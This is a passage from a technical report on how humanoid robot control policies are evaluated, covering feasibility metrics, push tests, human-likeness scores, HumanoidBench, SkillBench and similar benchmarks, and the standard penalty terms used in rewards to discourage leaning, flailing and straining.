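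**Error** shows when a policy collects intermediate rewards without finishing the task. It is measured only at the final state, so a robot that happens to fall through its target on the last step has an error of zero. The mean error over 20 runs also doesn't show how many runs succeeded. On PackageLift, where the robot must raise a package to within 10 cm of a given height, SkillBlender's mean error was 2.4 cm with a standard deviation of 6.9 cm. Eighteen perfect runs and two that missed by 24 cm would give roughly those figures.

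**Tilt** measures leaning but not twisting, so a waist stuck in a 45-degree twist doesn't increase it. A robot that can bend at the waist could also fold its trunk forwards over a level pelvis without increasing tilt, but SkillBench's robots can't do this because their torsos only turn. The formula needs absolute values because, with signed angles, a robot that swayed from side to side could average zero.

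**Root height** exposes crawling, kneeling and collapse, but it is misleading for any task that requires squatting, such as PackageLift. SkillBlender completed PackageLift with an average root height of 0.717 m. A method that switches between skills one at a time scored better, at 0.953 m, even though it left the package 62 cm from its target. Measuring how far root height is from the height the task requires would fix this, but someone would have to work out that height for every task.

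**Average torque** shows when a robot strains its motors for long periods, but not when torque briefly exceeds a motor's limit. If one of the H1's 19 joints applies 300 N·m for 2% of a run, the average rises by 0.3 N·m, which is hard to notice beside the FarReach averages of 13.5 and 23.4 N·m. The average also counts the same torque equally in a large hip motor and a small elbow motor. Dividing each torque by the motor's maximum corrects for that, but not for heat, which grows roughly with the square of torque. Alternating between 0 and 40 N·m heats a motor about twice as much as a steady 20 N·m, although the average torque is the same.

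**Average power** detects flailing because power is torque multiplied by speed, but it misses static strain. A joint pressing against its mechanical stop is not moving, so its mechanical power is zero even if its motor is getting hot.

### A robot that does nothing

Feasibility metrics can be misleading without the error. In SkillBench's BoxPush task, the robot pushes a box across a table. Among the six methods that Kuang and colleagues compared on the H1, the one that switches between skills had the lowest tilt (0.003 radians), the greatest root height (0.986 m), the lowest torque (8.7 N·m) and the lowest power (2.8 W), but it left the box 11.2 cm from the target, more than twice the permitted 5 cm. SkillBlender left the box 0.9 cm from the target and did worse on all four feasibility metrics.

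Kuang and colleagues mark the best feasibility values in their tables only among methods whose mean error is within the threshold. This is sensible because the alternative, a weighted sum of accuracy and feasibility, needs weights that nobody knows, and a large enough weight on torque would again give standing still the best score.

Even among successful policies, the averages depend on how long the run lasts. A robot that swings its arms at 200 W for one second and then stands still for nine has an average power of about 20 W. If the run ends after two seconds, the average is 100 W. Measuring the total energy used to complete the task avoids this problem.

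A feasibility metric is also weaker evidence once it is part of the reward. For instance, a penalty on average torque is the same whether the policy spreads a given effort evenly or applies it in bursts, so a low average after training is little evidence against bursts. It helps to keep some measures out of the reward and use them for testing.

### Smoothness, slipping, energy and limits

Roboticists use several other measures, each of which covers some of the gaps above.

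| Measure | Definition | Exposes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint acceleration | $\lvert q_{t+1}-2q_t+q_{t-1}\rvert/\Delta t^2$, in rad/s² | Shaking and violent swings | A slow lean |
| Joint jerk | Change in acceleration per second, in rad/s³ | Vibration and abrupt starts | Smooth motion with excessive force |
| Action change | $\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert$ | Rapid switching of joint targets | A constant, extreme target |
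| Foot slip | Horizontal speed of a foot while it touches the ground, in m/s | Skating | A foot gliding just above the ground |
| Cost of transport | $E/(mgd)$: energy over weight times distance | Stomping and wasteful gaits | Strange but efficient gaits |
| Limit violations | Share of steps beyond a joint's angle, speed or torque limit | Brief peaks | Constant running just under a limit |

Calculating acceleration and jerk from differences between samples amplifies noise. At 50 samples a second, an error of one thousandth of a radian in a single sample changes the computed acceleration by up to 5 rad/s² and the jerk by up to 375 rad/s³. Sampling can also hide vibration. At the same rate, a joint vibrating at exactly 50 cycles a second appears still. Action change avoids sensor noise, but its values depend on how each project scales its actions, so they are rarely comparable between papers.

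The documentation for Kimodo, a motion-generation model from NVIDIA, describes an evaluation that computes foot slip on both the generated motion and the recorded motion for the same test case. The recording's foot slip, which can be above zero, provides a realistic standard for what is acceptable in the generated motion.

Cost of transport is unusual among these measures because a motionless robot scores badly on it. If the robot travels no distance, any energy use makes the cost infinite, so the measure is useless for tasks in which the robot should stay in place.

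Checking for limit violations reveals momentary errors that an average hides. *Traceable Human-to-Humanoid Sign Language Benchmarking* (2026) converts recordings of human signing into motions for a Unitree G1 with robotic hands. Some recordings contain abnormal jumps between frames, equivalent to joint speeds of 9 and 21 rad/s. The robot can't execute these jumps because its arm joints can reach only between 4 and 5.4 rad/s and its fingers 4.8. In a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second, a single jump at 21 rad/s would raise that joint's mean speed by only 0.07 rad/s.

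Counting limit violations can miss problems in simulation. If the simulator caps every torque at the motor's limit, the applied torque never exceeds it, so the engineer has to count how often the controller commanded more. Similarly, a waist joint resting against its stop never passes it. Measuring the time spent close to a limit detects both problems.

### Averages that hide a failure

Engineers also use metrics during training, to decide when a policy is ready for something harder. A curriculum is a sequence of increasingly difficult versions of a task, and a gate moves the policy up a level once some statistic of its recent episodes passes a threshold. Bora used the tracking error, the gap between each joint's angle and the reference motion, averaged over all $n$ joints and all $T$ steps of the motion:

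$$\bar e = \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|e_{j,t}|$$

Now let a single joint be off by an angle $\delta$ for a share $s$ of the motion, while no other error exceeds $\epsilon$. That joint makes up only one $n$-th of the average, and it is wrong only part of the time, so

$$\bar e \le \frac{s\,\delta}{n} + \epsilon$$

If the gate lets a policy through whenever $\bar e < \beta$, it therefore lets through any failure of this kind with

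$$\delta < \frac{n\,(\beta - \epsilon)}{s}$$

With ten joints and a threshold of 0.25 radians, the gate accepts an error of up to 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, in one joint for 30% of the motion if everything else is perfect. If the other errors are as large as 0.1 radians, it still accepts 5 radians, or 286 degrees, so it would not reject any physically possible failure of one joint.

Bora found this out when training the humanoid to stand on one leg and lift the other. The lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees (1.03 radians), yet the logged mean error was between 0.06 and 0.07 radians, about a quarter of the threshold. The bound explains this, since a miss of that size for 30% of the motion adds only 0.03 radians to a ten-joint average. The gate never blocked an increase in the height of the lift, so the height rose seven times, as often as the rate limit allowed. Requiring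 the robot not to fall made no difference, because it kept both feet on the ground.

The corrected gate uses the peak error over the joints that the motion moves, averaged over episodes. It also checks the outcome by requiring the lifted foot to reach a minimum height and carry less than 1 newton for a minimum part of the swing. Logging the number of refusals is an easy additional check.

However, a stricter gate can be impossible to pass. At one point, Bora required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, when the reference motion at half its full height reached only about 30%. Playing the reference through the motors without a policy shows what is achievable, and the threshold should be no higher than that. A peak is also sensitive to one unlucky sample, so I expect a high percentile to work better than the maximum for a noisy real robot.

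### Errors created by the test

A policy can also score well because of exploration noise, since training logs usually record the robot while PPO is adding that noise to its actions. In Bora's logs, the foot it was meant to lift reached 61–69% of its target height, but without the noise the foot didn't lift at all. The noise shifted the ankle targets by about 40 degrees, which tipped the foot onto its toe and raised the foot's centre of mass while it still carried about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight.

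The correction is to test the policy with the noise switched off, and to count the foot's height only while the foot carries less than 1 newton. Running more episodes would only have measured the effect of the noise more precisely.

Timing distorted another test, in which Bora reset all the simulated robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed them. From one side, a push that changed a robot's speed by 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 m/s knocked over 50%. Because the robots had all started walking at the same moment, each push hit every robot at the same point in its stride. The test therefore measured how vulnerable the gait was at that point, and using more robots would not have corrected this.

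Bora corrected this by pushing each robot at a random moment within a one-second window. The fall rate for walking robots then rose with the size of the push, from 3% at 0.5 m/s to 27% at 1.0 m/s, 35% at 1.5 m/s and 47% at 2.0 m/s. For standing robots, it rose from 10% to 62%. A large difference between left and right pushes also disappeared. Some bias can remain if the window is not a whole number of strides. For example, if a stride takes 0.8 seconds, a one-second window samples a quarter of the stride twice as often as the rest.

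Two other mistakes involved comparing or combining results. Bora's script was meant to find the largest push the robot survived in every direction, but it returned the largest it survived in any direction. It therefore reported a clean result when another direction had a 38% fall rate. Using the worst direction's result fixes this. The other mistake was saving the policy between training stages without its curriculum level. When training restarted, commanded speeds dropped from 1.7 m/s to 1.0 m/s and the terrain level from 5.6 to 3.5. Fall rates before and after the restart were measured on different tasks, so the two policies could be compared only under a fixed set of test conditions.

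### Pushing a real robot

The tests described so far all took place in a simulator. On hardware, researchers long relied on videos and on pushing the robot by hand, which nobody else could repeat. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha et al., 2024) proposed five measurements that need only cheap equipment, and tried them on Digit, a commercial humanoid.

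Their first measurement is the share of pushes that make a standing robot fall. A rope attached to the robot at a height of 122 cm runs to a hanging weight held by magnets. A microcontroller lets the weight pull for a set time and then disconnects it. Forces ranged from 79 to 214 newtons and durations from 200 to 500 milliseconds. The team planned five trials at each setting but stopped at the first fall to protect the robot.

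The other measurements need little equipment beyond a tape measure. The robot starts inside a circle about 60 cm across and turns on the spot at 0.5 rad/s for 1, 5 or 30 seconds. The team records the error in its heading and how far its feet drift out of the circle. The robot then walks for ten seconds at a commanded 1 m/s, and the team calculates its true speed from the distance covered. For the same walk, the team adds up the positive work of the motors and divides it by the distance to get the energy used per metre. Digit has no torque sensors, so the team uses estimated torques to calculate the work.

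Van Marum and colleagues compared the manufacturer's controller with two policies trained by reinforcement learning. One policy's reward was tied to a clock that sets the rhythm of the steps, while the other had a looser reward, mainly for keeping one foot on the ground at a time. When pushed sideways, the policy with the looser reward sometimes survived a large push but fell after a smaller one. Some of that could be chance, since there were at most five trials per setting, but the researchers suspected the training was the cause. Training pushes lasted only 20 milliseconds, at 200–800 newtons, so they delivered at most 16 newton-seconds. The test pushes ranged from about that much to 107 newton-seconds.

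They retrained the policy with longer, gentler pushes, and it then passed every test and also withstood single pushes of 258 newtons. But they had deliberately made the training pushes resemble those in the test, so the perfect score is weaker evidence that the policy can handle other disturbances, such as a trip. Five successes in five trials at one setting are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence, although success at every setting makes such a high rate unlikely.

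No controller was best at everything. On the ten-second walk, the manufacturer's controller averaged 0.74 m/s, the clock-based policy 1.04 and the looser policy 1.13, although in simulation the looser policy had walked slightly too slowly. The manufacturer's controller drifted up to 2 metres while turning for 30 seconds, but used at least 33 joules per metre less than the learned policies, which stomped. For a robot of Digit's weight, that difference is about 0.08 in cost of transport. A hardware failure prevented the team from measuring the retrained policy's walking speed or energy use, so it is unclear whether its extra robustness made it slower or less efficient.

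Speed accuracy also does not measure how the robot moves. When van Marum and colleagues trained a policy in simulation on rewards for velocity and orientation alone, it followed its commands by hopping with both feet.

Push tests are still not standardised. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes hitting a humanoid with a 10 kg ball released from 1.3 metres, and estimates an impulse of up to about 50 newton-seconds, which matches the ball's momentum after such a drop. A rope pulling for half a second can deliver the same impulse, but the ball delivers it in much less time, so the two tests may not be equally hard.

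### Judging whether motion looks human

A robot can pass all of these tests and still move in a way that looks wrong to people. This is hard to measure, partly because there are so many competing formulas. In *Towards Unifying Human Likeness*, Meixner, Carl and colleagues note the lack of standard criteria and propose combining existing metrics in one weighted sum. More recent work has added more measures.

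One group of measures compares the robot's movements with recordings. *HuBE* (2025) uses the Fréchet Motion Distance, which compares the statistics of a set of generated movements with those of a set of human ones. A program turns each movement into a list of numerical features. In its standard form, the distance between two sets with feature means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$ is

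$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

This measure detects a policy whose movements are all unlike human ones, or all like one another, but it can miss one dangerous movement among many good ones. It also assumes, as *HuBE* states, that the recorded human motion is appropriate, which may not be true for a robot without a flexible spine.

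*BRIDGE* (2026) separates errors due to the robot's body from errors due to its controller. Its human-likeness score combines the error from fitting a human movement to the body with the error the policy makes when following the fitted movement. An engineer needs to see both, because training cannot remove an error caused by a missing joint.

Other researchers ask people to judge the movements. *ViT-H* (2026) showed 20 volunteers a video of a person alongside two robot versions of the movement and asked them to choose the better one. Appearance can influence such judgements, so *Towards Motion Turing Test* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) converted robot and human movements to the same digital body before asking whether people could tell them apart. Its dataset contains 1,000 sequences from 11 humanoid models and 10 people, and 30 annotators took part.

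Human judgement is slow, so Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanTracker*, trained a model to predict it. Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics compared pairs of simulated robots following the same reference motion, mostly in five-second clips. The model gives each clip a score $r$ and learns from the standard Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer clip A to clip B is

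$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The learned HumanScore agreed with the researchers' choices on 91% of the test pairs in which they had a clear preference, compared with 50% for guessing. The best simple measures, errors in joint velocity and in the positions of body parts, each agreed on 84%, only about seven points lower. Error in joint angles agreed on 80%, foot-contact accuracy on 79%, jerk on 72% and acceleration on 69%.

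Foot skating helps explain the gap. A robot's feet can slide across the floor while its joint angles stay nearly right, so the sliding barely changes the average joint error. Joint error has another weakness in this benchmark, because Liu and colleagues calculate it only over the part of the motion the robot completes. On highly dynamic movements, a policy called TWIST2 had a slightly lower error than one called SONIC (0.112 radians against 0.118), but it completed only 40% of the movements, compared with 82% for SONIC.

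Human ratings also miss some problems. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people judged a robot's handwriting. They reported that the geometry of the motion influenced them most and its speed least, with average ratings of 3.7 and 2.8 out of 5. Forces are even harder to judge by eye. For example, the G1 that overheated its motors at 3 m/s looked fine on video.

HumanScore uses contact forces and motor commands, but its training labels come from people watching videos. These viewers followed a fixed order of criteria, starting with balance, then jitter and foot sliding, so another panel with different instructions might produce a different score. Liu and colleagues mention reward optimisation as future work. A policy trained to maximise HumanScore would again be optimising a proxy, and the 91% agreement comes from policies that were not trained to raise the score.

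## Benchmarks with many tasks

Most of the tests so far measure a policy on one task. Tuning a penalty while a robot reaches for a box reveals little about whether the same penalty will let the robot sit down. For example, rewarding a high pelvis stops a reaching robot from sinking to the floor, but it also discourages the robot from squatting to pick up a package.

Suppose a penalty with weight $\lambda$ works on task $k$ only between $a_k$ and $b_k$. Below $a_k$ the robot still exploits the reward, and above $b_k$ it stops doing the task. One weight can serve every task only if

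$$\max_k a_k \le \min_k b_k$$

Adding a task to a benchmark can make it harder, but never easier, to find one regularisation setting that works for every task. If a penalty on leaning works between 2 and 20 for reaching but between 0.1 and 1 for kicking, no single value works for both, and an engineer who retunes the penalty for each task will never notice the conflict. A fair test keeps the regularisation fixed across tasks, ideally including some that the engineer did not use for tuning.

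### HumanoidBench and its rewards

*HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) contains 27 simulated tasks, 12 of locomotion and 15 of manipulation. The robot is usually a Unitree H1 with two dexterous hands, which raise the number of actuators from 19 to 61. The locomotion tasks include walking, running, crawling through a tunnel, sitting down and balancing on an unstable board. The manipulation tasks include pushing a box, opening a door, unloading a truck and swinging on a high bar.

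Most of the rewards use a tolerance function, $\mathrm{tol}(x,(l,u),m)$, which equals 1 while $x$ is between $l$ and $u$ and falls smoothly outside that range, over a distance set by $m$. The reward for walking is a product:

$$R = \text{height}\times\text{upright}\times e\times \mathrm{tol}(v_x,(1,\infty),1)$$

The height factor is 1 when the head is at least 1.65 m above the ground, and the upright factor is 1 when the cosine of the torso's tilt is at least 0.9. The effort factor $e$ falls as the control signals grow, and $v_x$ is the forward speed in metres per second.

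Because the factors multiply, a robot can't make up for a collapsed posture by moving faster. The tolerances are loose, though. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a tilt of 26 degrees, so the upright factor doesn't penalise any smaller lean, although the height factor reduces the reward if the head drops far enough. The effort factor never goes below 0.8, so strenuous motion loses at most a fifth of the reward. The speed term sets no upper limit on speed, so a robot that sprints earns just as much as one that walks at close to 1 m/s, which is the stated objective.

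The influence of posture also varies a great deal between tasks. In walking it multiplies the whole reward. In the pole task, where the robot walks through a forest of thin poles, half the reward depends on standing stably and half on speed, so a robot that stands still earns about half the maximum. Stable standing accounts for a fifth of the reward in lifting a barbell and a tenth in opening a door. In the box-pushing task it counts for nothing:

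$$R = 1000\cdot\mathbb{1}[d_{\text{goal}}<0.05] - d_{\text{goal}} - 0.1\,d_{\text{hand}}$$

Here $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance from the box to its destination and $d_{\text{hand}}$ the distance from the left hand to the box, both in metres. The episode ends as soon as the box arrives. On the high bar, the upright term is reversed because the robot should finish upside down. HumanoidBench therefore scores a method on tasks whose rewards restrain motion to very different degrees, and differences in how the robot moves may come from the reward rather than the method.

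### Scoring by return

HumanoidBench scores a policy by its undiscounted return and compares it with a success threshold. For most locomotion tasks, the threshold is 700 or 800 points out of a maximum of about 1,000. In the original experiments, Sferrazza and colleagues ran each algorithm for about 48 hours with three random seeds. There were 31 tasks, counting easy and hard versions separately. At least one algorithm passed the threshold on only four of them when measured by average return (walking, standing, crawling and the simpler version of sitting), and on 11 when measured by the best episode of each run.

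Best-episode scores can be misleading. The algorithm DreamerV3 averaged −1,252 points on box-pushing but had a best episode of 1,000 in every run, which shows only that the box reached its destination at least once in each.

In the reaching task, a robot can get a high return without doing the task. At each step, it earns up to 5 points for keeping its pelvis upright, 5 if its left hand is within a metre of the target and another 10 if the hand is within 5 cm. A robot that stands upright near the target and never touches it can therefore collect 10,000 points over 1,000 steps, while the threshold is 12,000. The best episodes of DreamerV3 and of TD-MPC2, an algorithm that learns a model and plans with it, averaged 9,832 and 9,728. Both averages are about 80% of the threshold, but they suggest that neither algorithm learned to keep the robot's hand on the target for long.

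Sferrazza and colleagues also saw versions of the survival problem described earlier, in which robots learn to stay alive rather than complete the task. On the high bar, the robot learned to hold on, which kept the episode going, but had difficulty swinging its body over. In the hurdles task, it ran at the right speed and then adopted a pose that let it hit the hurdle without falling.

PPO hardly learned to walk in these experiments, which ran only four copies of the simulation in parallel. A reward can look safe because the algorithm is too weak to exploit it.

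### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use HumanoidBench, often with a budget of one million steps. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on the H1 without hands. The best average scores passed the threshold of 700 on crawling (968) and the pole task (883). They fell short on hurdles (412 of the required 700), the two balancing tasks (475 and 136 of 800) and the maze (345 of 1,200).

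Hands still make the tasks harder. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) compared seven methods on six tasks with hands. The best score passed the threshold only on simple sitting, with 942 points against a threshold of 750. On the door task, the best score was 320 out of 600. These runs were much shorter than DreamerV3's original ten million steps, so a method that scored low might still succeed with more training.

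Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced the SimbaV2 algorithm and reports that it scored 723 on the easier balancing task and 202 on hurdles after a million steps. In the 2026 comparison of eight methods, SimbaV2 scored 378 and 61 with the same nominal budget. The first results average three seeds and the second average ten, but the confidence intervals do not overlap, so the gap is more likely due to a difference in set-up than to chance.

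Many papers convert returns to a common scale before averaging them. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{threshold}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R$ is the return and $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return from random actions. A random policy scores 0 and a policy at the success threshold scores 1. The correction matters on crawling, where random actions already earn 273 points. However, a strong result on one task can still hide a failure on another. The best crawling score above becomes 1.63 and the best maze score 0.22. Their average, 0.92, looks like near-success on both tasks unless the scores are capped at 1.

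Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WarpSAC*, include HumanoidBench among eight families of benchmarks. Their main comparison uses the area under the curve of normalised score against training steps, which rewards fast learning as well as a high final score. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, trained one agent on many HumanoidBench tasks at once, and report the best results so far within a million interactions. They describe the variety of tasks as a regulariser because it stops the agent's learned model of the physics from fitting only the situations that arise in one task. This differs from the sense used in this report, since the variety of tasks does not penalise leaning or flailing.

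### A planner on the same rewards

In *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) tested the rewards with model predictive control (MPC) instead of a trained policy. They chose three tasks, Stand, Walk and Push, and ran each version of the planner six times. Because the planner minimises a cost, they converted each reward $r$ into a cost of roughly $|1-r|$.

With only the benchmark's own reward, the robot in Push lunged at the box to get it to the target as fast as possible and ended up in postures it could not recover from. In Walk it started well, but the median reward fell almost to zero once the run passed two seconds.

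Meser and colleagues then added seven cost terms to stabilise the robot. For each term, the right-hand column below gives a HumanoidBench task that the term could obstruct if its weight and target stayed the same.

| Stabilising term | A task it could obstruct |
|---|---|
| Height of the head above the ground | Crawling through a tunnel |
| Height of the pelvis above the feet | Sitting down |
| Speed of the centre of mass | Running at 5 m/s |
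| Balance: whether the centre of mass is over the feet | Swinging on the high bar |
| Departure from a standard posture | Picking up a package |
| Direction the robot faces | Turning corners in a maze |
| Size of the control signal | Lifting a barbell |

Three additional terms guide the task itself by measuring the distance from the object to its target and from each hand to the object. With all these terms, the planner scored higher on the original HumanoidBench reward than both the unmodified planner and the published reinforcement learning results. In Walk, its median reward stayed at the maximum of 1 after the unmodified planner had failed.

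The planner's short horizon helps explain the failure in Walk. It looked only 0.35 seconds ahead. If we treat the robot as a mass balanced one metre above its feet, a small lean $\theta_0$ grows from rest as

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0\cosh\!\big(t\sqrt{g/h}\big)$$

where $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $h$ is the height of the mass. A lean of 5 degrees reaches only about 8 degrees by the end of the plan, well within the 26 degrees that the upright factor ignores. After a full second, the robot would be well on its way to the floor. The added balance term registers the problem much sooner, because a 5-degree lean already moves the centre of mass about 9 cm sideways.

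The Walk reward also makes recovery harder because it multiplies its factors. Once the height factor has dropped to 0.01, raising the speed factor from 0 to 1 adds at most 0.01 to the reward, so the planner has almost nothing to guide it until the robot is nearly upright again. Separate cost terms for height and balance still change with small improvements.

Meser and colleagues measured how smoothly the robot moved by averaging its squared joint velocities. The added terms lowered this average from 1.49 to 0.01 in Stand, from 1.67 to 1.45 in Walk, and from 1.66 to 1.60 in Push. Only the improvement in Stand is convincing. In Walk, the unmodified planner's results had a standard deviation of 0.87, about four times the difference. Joint velocity may also make the unmodified planner look better than it is, since a robot lying on the floor can have slow joints.

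The study covers three of HumanoidBench's 27 tasks, and it added the stabilising and guiding terms together, so it is unclear which terms mattered most. Tuning seven weights separately for every task would mean setting 189 weights. The method is also slow, taking almost 25 minutes on a laptop to plan eight seconds of walking.

### Longer episodes and repeated goals

Meser and colleagues argue that HumanoidBench's episodes are too short, and give the length of Walk and Stand as two seconds. As with Sims's toppling creatures, an episode can end before a loss of balance lowers the score. They propose longer episodes and repeated tasks with changing goals, so that a robot does better if it finishes each task in a posture from which it can start the next.

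The two-second figure is questionable. Sferrazza and colleagues give a limit of 1,000 steps at 50 control steps per second, or 20 seconds. Counting each step as one 0.002-second physics step would give two seconds. The same count would explain why Meser and colleagues' Push episodes last one second, since Push has a limit of 500 steps. If the original policies had 20 seconds, a robot that fell after two seconds would have scored at most about 100 points in Walk, far below the threshold of 700.

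Their argument holds for Push whatever the time limit, because the episode ends when the box arrives. Suppose a robot that lunges gets the box to its target in one second and then cannot get up, while a careful robot takes 1.5 seconds and stays on its feet. With 50 steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, the 1,000-point bonus is worth 605 points to the first robot and 471 to the second, so training favours the lunge. If a new target appears after each success and the careful robot takes 1.5 seconds every time, its total becomes

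$$1000\cdot\frac{0.99^{75}}{1-0.99^{75}}\approx 889$$

The lunging robot still gets 605, so repeating the goal makes the careful robot score higher without adding a posture term. The lunging robot would score higher if the careful one needed more than about 1.9 seconds per target, because the discount factor would then shrink the later bonuses too much.

Repeated goals also don't prescribe a posture, so they are easier to apply across many tasks than a fixed standard pose. But they penalise only postures that hinder the next goal, so a robot could lean and strain its motors through every repetition and still earn all the bonuses.

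### The design of SkillBench

Unlike HumanoidBench, SkillBench (Kuang et al., 2025) has no posture terms in its task rewards. It measures posture and effort afterwards, with the feasibility metrics described in the previous section. Each reward has one or two terms, and each term is an exponential that falls as distance or angle increases, as in the FarReach reward.

| Task | Grade | Success threshold | What the reward pays for, with maximum points |
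|---|---|---|---|
| FarReach | Easy | 5 cm | Both wrists at their targets (5) |
| ButtonPress | Easy | 5 cm | Left wrist at the button (5), right arm in its pose (0.5) |
| CabinetClose | Easy | 1 cm | Wrists at the cabinet (5), doors closed (5) |
| FootballShoot | Medium | 1.5 m | Torso at the ball's starting point (1), ball at the goal (5) |
| BoxPush | Medium | 5 cm | Box at its target (5), wrists at the box (5) |
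| PackageLift | Medium | 10 cm | Package at the right height (5), wrists at the package (5) |
| BoxTransfer | Hard | 5 cm | Box on the other table (5), wrists at the box (1) |
| PackageCarry | Hard | 10 cm | Package at its destination (5), wrists at the package (5) |

The grades reflect how long a task takes and how much contact it involves. The thresholds vary in strictness. A FarReach robot at the threshold earns 82% of the maximum reward, while a robot whose football stops 1.5 m from the goal position earns only 22% of the points for the ball. The risk that a robot settles for an intermediate reward also varies. In BoxPush, a robot that keeps its wrists at the box without moving it earns at least half the maximum, but in BoxTransfer the same behaviour guarantees only a sixth.

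Besides the H1, SkillBench supports two other Unitree humanoids. The G1 is smaller, at about 1.2 m tall, and the H1-2 is roughly the H1's size. Both have 21 movable joints in this suite, and the wrists and hands are fixed on all three robots. Researchers can therefore change the robot's size while keeping a similar arrangement of joints, or add ankle joints while keeping a similar size.

The suite also includes four primitive skills, each a pretrained policy for a basic ability. One walks at a commanded velocity, one reaches for two points while standing in place, one squats to a given height and one steps onto chosen points on the floor. In SkillBlender, these skills restrain the motion, and their networks stay frozen while the task changes. This is close to the fair test described at the start of this section, but a person still chose which skills to combine for each task, such as walking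 and stepping for football.

The choice of tasks also favours the method. Kuang and colleagues designed both the skills and the benchmark, and none of the eight tasks requires the robot to crawl, kneel, sit or lie down. Their main comparison omits PPO with hand-tuned penalties, so it does not test whether blended skills restrain motion better than the penalties engineers normally add.

### Mimicking-Bench and newer suites

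Kuang and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including Mimicking-Bench, for having no measures of feasibility. That is not quite right. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mimicking-Bench*, count a run as successful only if the robot reaches the required pose and also meets a limit on effort:

$$\max_i \lVert \tau_i v_i\rVert^2 < \lambda_P$$

Here $\tau_i$ and $v_i$ are the mean joint torque and mean joint velocity in frame $i$. A single frame with excessive power fails a run, whereas SkillBench's average power could hide such a frame. Averaging over the joints can still hide an excessive load on one joint. Nobody knows what limit a real robot would need, so the benchmark averages the success rates over four values of $\lambda_P$, each a fixed multiple of the last.

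The six tasks are sitting on a chair or a sofa, lying on a bed or a sofa, touching points near an object and lifting a box. They include about 11,000 object shapes and 23,000 recorded or generated human movements for the robot to learn from. Lying down is a useful test of any general rule about posture, because a robot lying successfully on a bed would fail SkillBench's feasibility checks on both root height and tilt.

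Several newer suites measure only whether the robot completes the task. *HumanoidMimicGen* (2026) introduces nine tasks in which a small error in where the robot stands can put an object out of reach, and scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Robots | Parallel simulation | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanoidBench (2024) | 27 | Mainly H1, with models of G1 and Digit | Limited unless most collisions are switched off | Return |
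| Mimicking-Bench (2024) | 6 | H1 | Yes, in Isaac Gym | Success, with a limit on peak effort |
| SkillBench (2025) | 8 | H1, G1, H1-2 | Yes, 4,096 copies in Isaac Gym for PPO | Final error and four feasibility metrics |
| HumanoidMimicGen's suite (2026) | 9 | G1 | Uses robosuite and MuJoCo | Success or failure |

Parallel simulation affects which exploits a benchmark can reveal. Sferrazza and colleagues ran 32,768 copies of a robot to pretrain a reaching skill, but they removed its hands and simulated only the collisions between its feet and the ground. Without other collisions, an arm can pass through the robot's body, so a policy could learn movements that a real robot can't make.

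Success rates are also the main measure in two other recent evaluations. *CHAMP* (2026) uses seven tasks from the SIMPLE suite, with ten trials at each of three levels of randomisation. *WB-WAM* (2026) uses HumanoidArena, which has three tasks with objects and four with the surrounding scene. Omitting a measure of feasibility is less risky when policies learn by copying demonstrations, as in *CHAMP*, because training does not search for whatever movement earns the most reward. Later fine-tuning such a policy to raise its success rate weakens that protection, and the benchmark will not detect a policy that succeeds by straining its motors.

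Other suites replace the tasks with a wide range of movements to follow. *OmniClone* (2026) introduces OmniBench, which has 60 short clips in each of six categories, including walking, squatting, jumping and handling objects. Liu and colleagues developed HumanScore for HumanTracker, a benchmark with about 153 hours of motion from 24 professional performers. The policies they tested were persistently weak on fast movements and those involving contact with the ground, which a test of only walking and reaching would have missed.

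## Penalties and constraints on motion

The most common way to discourage leaning, flailing and straining is to subtract points for them. If $c_i$ measures an unwanted feature of the motion and $\lambda_i$ is its weight, the reward for a step becomes

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \sum_i \lambda_i\,c_i(s,a)$$

Each penalty term takes a line or two of code. Choosing the weights takes longer, because the penalties and the task reward are added into one sum. A policy trained on that sum will move violently if this increases the task reward by more than it increases the penalties, and will do less of the task if this reduces the penalties by more than it reduces the task reward.

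### The standard terms

Most training programs for legged robots draw on the same short list.

| Penalised quantity | Usual formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | $\sum_j \tau_j^2$ | Straining the motors |
| Mechanical power | $\sum_j \lvert\tau_j\dot q_j\rvert$ | Flailing and stomping |
| Joint acceleration | $\sum_j \ddot q_j^{\,2}$ | Violent starts and stops |
| Change of action | $\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert^2$ | Jittering joint targets |
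| Joint limits | $\sum_j \max(0,\ \lvert q_j\rvert-0.9\,q_{\max,j})$ | Pressing against mechanical stops |
| Unwanted contact | Number of body parts with a contact force above a threshold | Arms hitting the trunk, landing on the knees |
| Posture | $g_x^2+g_y^2$ and $(z-z^*)^2$ | Leaning and crouching |

In the posture terms, $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the sideways components of the direction of gravity, measured from the robot's body. Both are zero when the robot stands upright. The desired pelvis height is $z^*$.

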